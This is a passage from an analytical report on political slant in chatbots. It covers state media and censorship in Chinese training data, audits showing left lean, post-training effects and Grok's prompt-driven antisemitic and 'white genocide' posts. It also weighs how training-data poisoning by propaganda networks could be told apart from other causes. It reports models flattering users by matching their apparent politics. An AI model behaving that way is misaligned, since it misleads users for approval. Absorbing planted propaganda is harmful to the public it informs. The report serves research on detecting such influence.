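The replication shows that the patterns were not limited to GPT-3.5 and other models of its time. It cannot resolve the dispute over their cause, because it repeats the same tests on models whose training data is also secret. It is also an author's check on his own work, published on a website and in a blog post. Waight and colleagues disclose that Messing accepted a job at Google DeepMind after the journal accepted the paper.

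### What censorship removes

A government can also change what a model learns by deleting text. Suppose that, of 1,000 web pages about the mayor of Karsova, 300 praise her, 300 are neutral and 400 criticise her. If her government takes down 360 of the critical pages, the share that praise her rises from 30 percent to 47 percent.

Searches of training data, like the one in CulturaX, cannot detect what censorship has removed because they count only the pages that are present. Censorship may still matter as much as scripted news, since Tice and colleagues changed a model's behaviour more by removing ordinary discussion of AI than by adding hostile text.

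Waight and colleagues treat censorship as one of two ways the state shapes training data, but their experiment with Llama did not test it separately. The ordinary web text they used for comparison came largely from China's censored internet. If that text made Llama more favourable to the government partly because critical pages were missing, some of the apparent effect of the Chinese language is really an effect of the state. Counting only the difference between scripted news and ordinary text would then underestimate the government's influence, while counting the whole shift would include the effect of text that people wrote out of sincere patriotism.

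They cite earlier work that addresses censorship more directly. For *Censorship of online encyclopedias* (2021), two of the team, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, compared Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia that operates under Chinese censorship, with Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. They trained word embeddings on each encyclopedia. Word embeddings are simpler than language models and represent a word by the words that appear near it. The two encyclopedias produced very different associations for ideas such as democracy and freedom, and for people and events in Chinese history. The comparison keeps the language and type of text the same, which chatbot audits cannot do. But the encyclopedias also have different editors, some of whom would have disagreed about democracy even without censorship.

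Filters do not help against censorship, because the problem is missing text. A developer would have to find or commission that text, or give more weight to the independent Chinese sources that remain. State-owned outlets also seldom charge readers, which adds to the imbalance that independent publishers create when they block crawlers.

### Measured against the conditions for a successful attack

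There is strong evidence that the text entered training data. The search of CulturaX found it directly in public data, and GPT and Claude models recited passages from it, which makes it very likely that commercial training data contains it too. In at least the early audits, the answers came from the models' weights, since the team ran those audits before Claude could search the web.

The favourable slant in Chinese appears in finished products, so it has survived commercial post-training. The evidence does not establish how much of the slant came from state media, since post-training may have weakened the state-media share and increased the rest. The Llama experiment cannot resolve this because its post-training was so light.

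The slant also appears across questions about leaders, courts, parties and elections, so it is a much broader political effect than agreement with a particular planted claim, such as the story about biological laboratories. It is still narrower than an ideology. The audits measured favourability towards governments, and they do not show whether asking a question in Chinese also changes a model's views on taxes, religion or abortion.

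It is harder to judge whether the effect exceeds ordinary variation between languages, because the team measured a difference between languages. The questions about other countries and the pattern across 37 countries make it unlikely that language alone is responsible, but differences in culture, in the amount of text online and in how critical a free press is could also contribute. This condition is probably met, though how much of the gap the state caused remains unknown.

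Nobody has shown that the slant would disappear from a commercial model trained without state media. In the closest evidence, adding state media scripts to the training data of Llama, which had been trained on almost no Chinese text, made it more favourable to the Chinese government. Removing the scripts from the training data of a model trained on a lot of Chinese text might have a much smaller effect, particularly if censorship had already removed opposing views.

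This case does not qualify as a deliberate attack, because the research team considers the influence so far unintentional. Even so, China's control of the press has probably given commercial models a modest bias in Chinese, and less certainly in other languages. Unlike an outside propagandist, the Chinese government could script the news and delete replies for years in a language written mostly by its own citizens.

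## Other causes of political slant in deployed models

Chatbots leaned left on political questionnaires before anyone suspected the Pravda network of publishing text to influence them. Anyone who claims that poisoning caused a model's slant has to rule out ordinary causes, such as the balance of opinion on the web and the developer's choices.

### How far chatbots lean

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three questionnaires to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. All six models leaned left on all three. On the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements about economic and social questions, they scored between −0.42 and −1.23 on a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right). The largest questionnaire used 1,540 questions from American opinion surveys, so the researchers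 could compare the models with real voters. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63 percent of the questions, and on 75 to 82 percent of the 293 that divided the parties most.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found similar results by another method, comparing votes generated by models with the records of real parliaments. The models came out left-leaning or centrist, with a clear negative bias towards right-wing conservative parties.

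Developers prefer to test how a chatbot treats each political side. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A GPT-5 model scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower than its predecessors. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

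OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. But that total includes responses on nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes and computer code. If, hypothetically, one response in 100 concerned politics, the rate among those responses could be as high as 1 percent.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests that took opposite sides, for example on Democratic and Republican health policy. A Claude model judged whether the two responses to each pair were equally helpful. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 percent for Grok 4, 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Llama 4. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 and 96 percent for two newer Claude models.

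Anthropic was grading its own products against its competitors', so it repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the judge. The two judges agreed 92 percent of the time. They disagreed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that this was because GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on which model is the judge.

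These scores are compatible with the questionnaire results, because a model can agree with Democrats on most survey questions and still write an equally good essay for either party. The scores also don't show which side a model favours when it fails. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a harsher result from a study by Forum AI, in which four chatbots' answers about elections failed 90 percent of the time. That figure doesn't show which side the chatbots favoured either, and it combines bias with factual errors and poor choice of sources.

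### Why the results change with the question

Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the 500 most partisan survey questions with one sentence added: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77 percent, depending on the model, to 14–43 percent. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised the share to 85–93 percent, and one from a university researcher hardly changed it.

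When a question gave no sign of the asker's politics, the models also seemed to treat the asker as someone on the left. When the researchers asked who was probably asking, the models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that political questionnaires partly measure sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

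But a model could have treated the added sentence as an instruction to answer as a Republican would, in which case it was following an instruction more than flattering the user. The researchers also point out that the models that started furthest to the left shifted the most. This is weak evidence about the reason for the shift, since there were only six models and those that started further left had more room to move right.

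Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, produced similar shifts by having seven open-weight models play invented characters. Across 200,000 characters, the political positions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters spanned 14 to 35 percent of the Political Compass, and those of the largest models spanned up to 49 percent.

A model's measured slant also depends on the task. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 political news reports, then compared the summaries with coverage of the same events by left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Gemini came out to the right of the other models, whereas in Törnberg and Schimmel's study it had tied for furthest left on the Political Compass. The studies may have used different versions of Gemini, but neither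 result alone would justify calling it left-wing or right-wing. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models placed themselves in the centre when asked directly, although their responses to individual statements put them on the libertarian left.

### Why these tests would miss a slant on one war

A propaganda campaign about Ukraine could succeed without changing any of these scores much. OpenAI took its topics from American party platforms and cultural disputes, and Anthropic says that it did not assess international politics. Suppose that planted text reduced a model's even-handedness from 95 percent to zero on two of Anthropic's 150 topics and left the others unchanged. If every topic counted equally, the overall score would be:

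95 × 148 ÷ 150 ≈ 93.7 percent

That loss of 1.3 points is smaller than the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic considers similarly even-handed.

A left-right scale also measures sympathy for a foreign government poorly, because people on both the far left and the far right may feel it. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored −1.23 on the Political Compass. Yet in NewsGuard's test on the Bucha massacre, DeepSeek was the only leading chatbot that did not identify it as a Russian atrocity.

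### The balance of ordinary web text

The left lean could come from text that nobody planted. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled English documents from the open datasets used to train three models and classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
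|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci example answers | Fine-tuning of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci preference pairs | Preference training of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

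In a test on news articles that people had already labelled, the language models used for classification correctly identified 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. A separate count, based on the known politics of news outlets, showed an imbalance in the same direction in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb.

Ceron and colleagues then gave the models 239 statements from European voting guides, on eight policy issues such as migration and social welfare. On average, a model's answers had a correlation of 0.88 with the positions in the dataset it was trained on. For Olmo 3, the correlation was already above 0.9 before post-training. But the pretraining datasets agreed so closely with one another (0.96 on average) that a model's answers would probably match another model's dataset almost as well as its own, which weakens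 the evidence that the data caused the answers. The team also says that the correlation does not establish causation.

In a sample of Dolma 3, the share of left-leaning documents was 1.67 percentage points higher than the share of right-leaning ones. Pravda's English pages made up at most 0.0017 percent of a Common Crawl release, so the ordinary imbalance is nearly 1,000 times as large. But it is spread over many subjects, while Pravda's pages concentrate on a few.

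Most developers train on largely the same web text, so a slant from this source should appear in models from many companies and change slowly as the web changes. It should also be present in their base models.

### Post-training and the preferences behind it

Post-training can strengthen a slant that began in pretraining. Few of the example answers used to train Olmo 3 were political, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones six to one. The answers also took a significantly stronger position than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues. The finished model's positions leaned the same way as the base model's, which suggests that post-training mostly amplified an existing slant. Olmo 3 was the only model in the study with data for every stage, so this may not be true of other models.

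In the next stage, developers train the model on workers' choices of the better of two answers. They may also train a reward model to predict these choices and score further answers automatically. If the workers prefer one side's arguments, the chatbot will learn to produce them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that the company hires workers through third-party platforms to choose between answers, but outsiders seldom know such workers' politics. The left-leaning majority in Olmo 3's preference pairs doesn't show that this training moved the model left, because that happens only if the preferred answers are further left than the rejected ones.

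There is more support for a different effect of human preferences, sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel cite research showing that people tend to prefer answers they agree with, so training on their choices plausibly rewards models for agreeing with the user. The direction of the resulting slant would depend on the user's apparent politics.

Developers also choose some political traits. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded Claude during training for matching written descriptions of its character. According to one description, nobody should be able to identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

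A slant from post-training should appear with a new version, affect one developer's models and be much weaker in the base model. It could still spread to other companies' models, because a model trained on another model's answers may pick up its political slant as well as its style. Anthropic lists synthetic data generated by other models among Opus 5's training material.

### The developer's instructions

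Most chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Changing this prompt can change the political slant of a chatbot's answers without any training.

The clearest case is Grok, which replies to users on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI acknowledged that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said it would publish Grok's system prompts from then on.

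Instructions caused trouble again that July, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI blamed an update that was active for 16 hours and included an instruction not to be afraid to offend politically correct people. The company said the update was independent of the underlying language model.

Both episodes began suddenly, affected only Grok and ended after xAI changed the instructions. If poisoned training data had been the cause, the behavior would not have stopped within days unless xAI had replaced or retrained the model. A user who saw only the answers might still have suspected poisoning, particularly in May, when Grok kept bringing up a single political claim.

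Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 show how a developer can separate the effects of the system prompt from those of training. The company measured even-handedness with and without the system prompt. Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 when tested without the prompt, so the prompt cannot explain that improvement. Outsiders can sometimes run the same comparison through a developer interface, which lets them leave out the chatbot's usual system prompt.

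### Legal control and political pressure

A government can also impose a slant through the developer. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. A Chinese company can comply by filtering training data, by post-training the model or by blocking answers in its app. If the company publishes the weights, people can run the model on their own computers without the app's filter, but the effects of training remain in the model.

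Legal control would be expected to affect several developers in the same country, and may affect their models' output in every language. Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro used official Chinese phrases even in English, which fits this pattern, though training on Chinese web text could also explain it.

American developers face a milder form of pressure. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) describes a July 2025 executive order that aims to keep "woke" AI systems out of government use. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had to deal with the new procurement rules. The order covers government purchases, but if a company adjusted a model that all its customers share, the answers would change for everyone.

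The order also makes it harder to detect poisoning by comparing older models with newer ones. It came during the twelve months in which Common Crawl collected nearly all its English Pravda pages. A model that became more favorable to Russian positions over that year might have learned from those pages, or its developer might have retrained it to accommodate American conservatives who oppose aid to Ukraine.

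### How poisoning would differ

Each cause should leave a somewhat different pattern. The table lists the patterns expected from how each cause works, since nobody has confirmed a case of political poisoning to compare them with.

| Cause | When the slant appears | Models affected | Languages affected | If the instructions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | Gradually, over several versions | Most developers' | All, to different degrees | Mostly stays |
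| Post-training | With a new version | One developer's, unless others train on its answers | Most or all | Mostly stays |
| Developer's instructions | Within hours | One product | All | Disappears |
| Legal control | When a developer starts to comply | One country's | Often all | Stays if it is in the weights |
| Training-data poisoning | With the first version trained on the planted text | Any whose developer kept that text | Mainly those of the planted text | Mostly stays |

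The Pravda network does not appear to have caused the left lean. The lean extends to domestic issues such as welfare and the environment, where a pro-Kremlin campaign has little to gain from moving models left. The imbalance in training text was also already present in The Pile, which dates from 2020, while the network's western sites opened in 2023.

Political slant caused by poisoning would be hardest to distinguish from slant caused by ordinary web text, because both reach the model through web pages collected for training. It would help to compare models trained before and after the suspected poisoning, on both the targeted issues and control topics, but a sudden change in ordinary writing about the targeted issues could still look like poisoning.

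Sycophancy is easier to check for. A researcher can put the same question to a model three times, posing as a user who supports Ukraine, one who supports Russia and one who gives no opinion. If the model gives a pro-Russian answer only to the user who supports Russia, it is probably adjusting its answer to match the user's opinion.

A researcher can compare a base model with the chatbot built on it to separate the effects of planted web text from those of post-training. A slant that appears only in the chatbot probably came from post-training. Ceron and colleagues found that base models answer political questions inconsistently, so this comparison needs many repeated questions. Outside researchers can make it for Olmo 3 and other models whose developers publish both versions, but only the developers can make it for ChatGPT or Claude.
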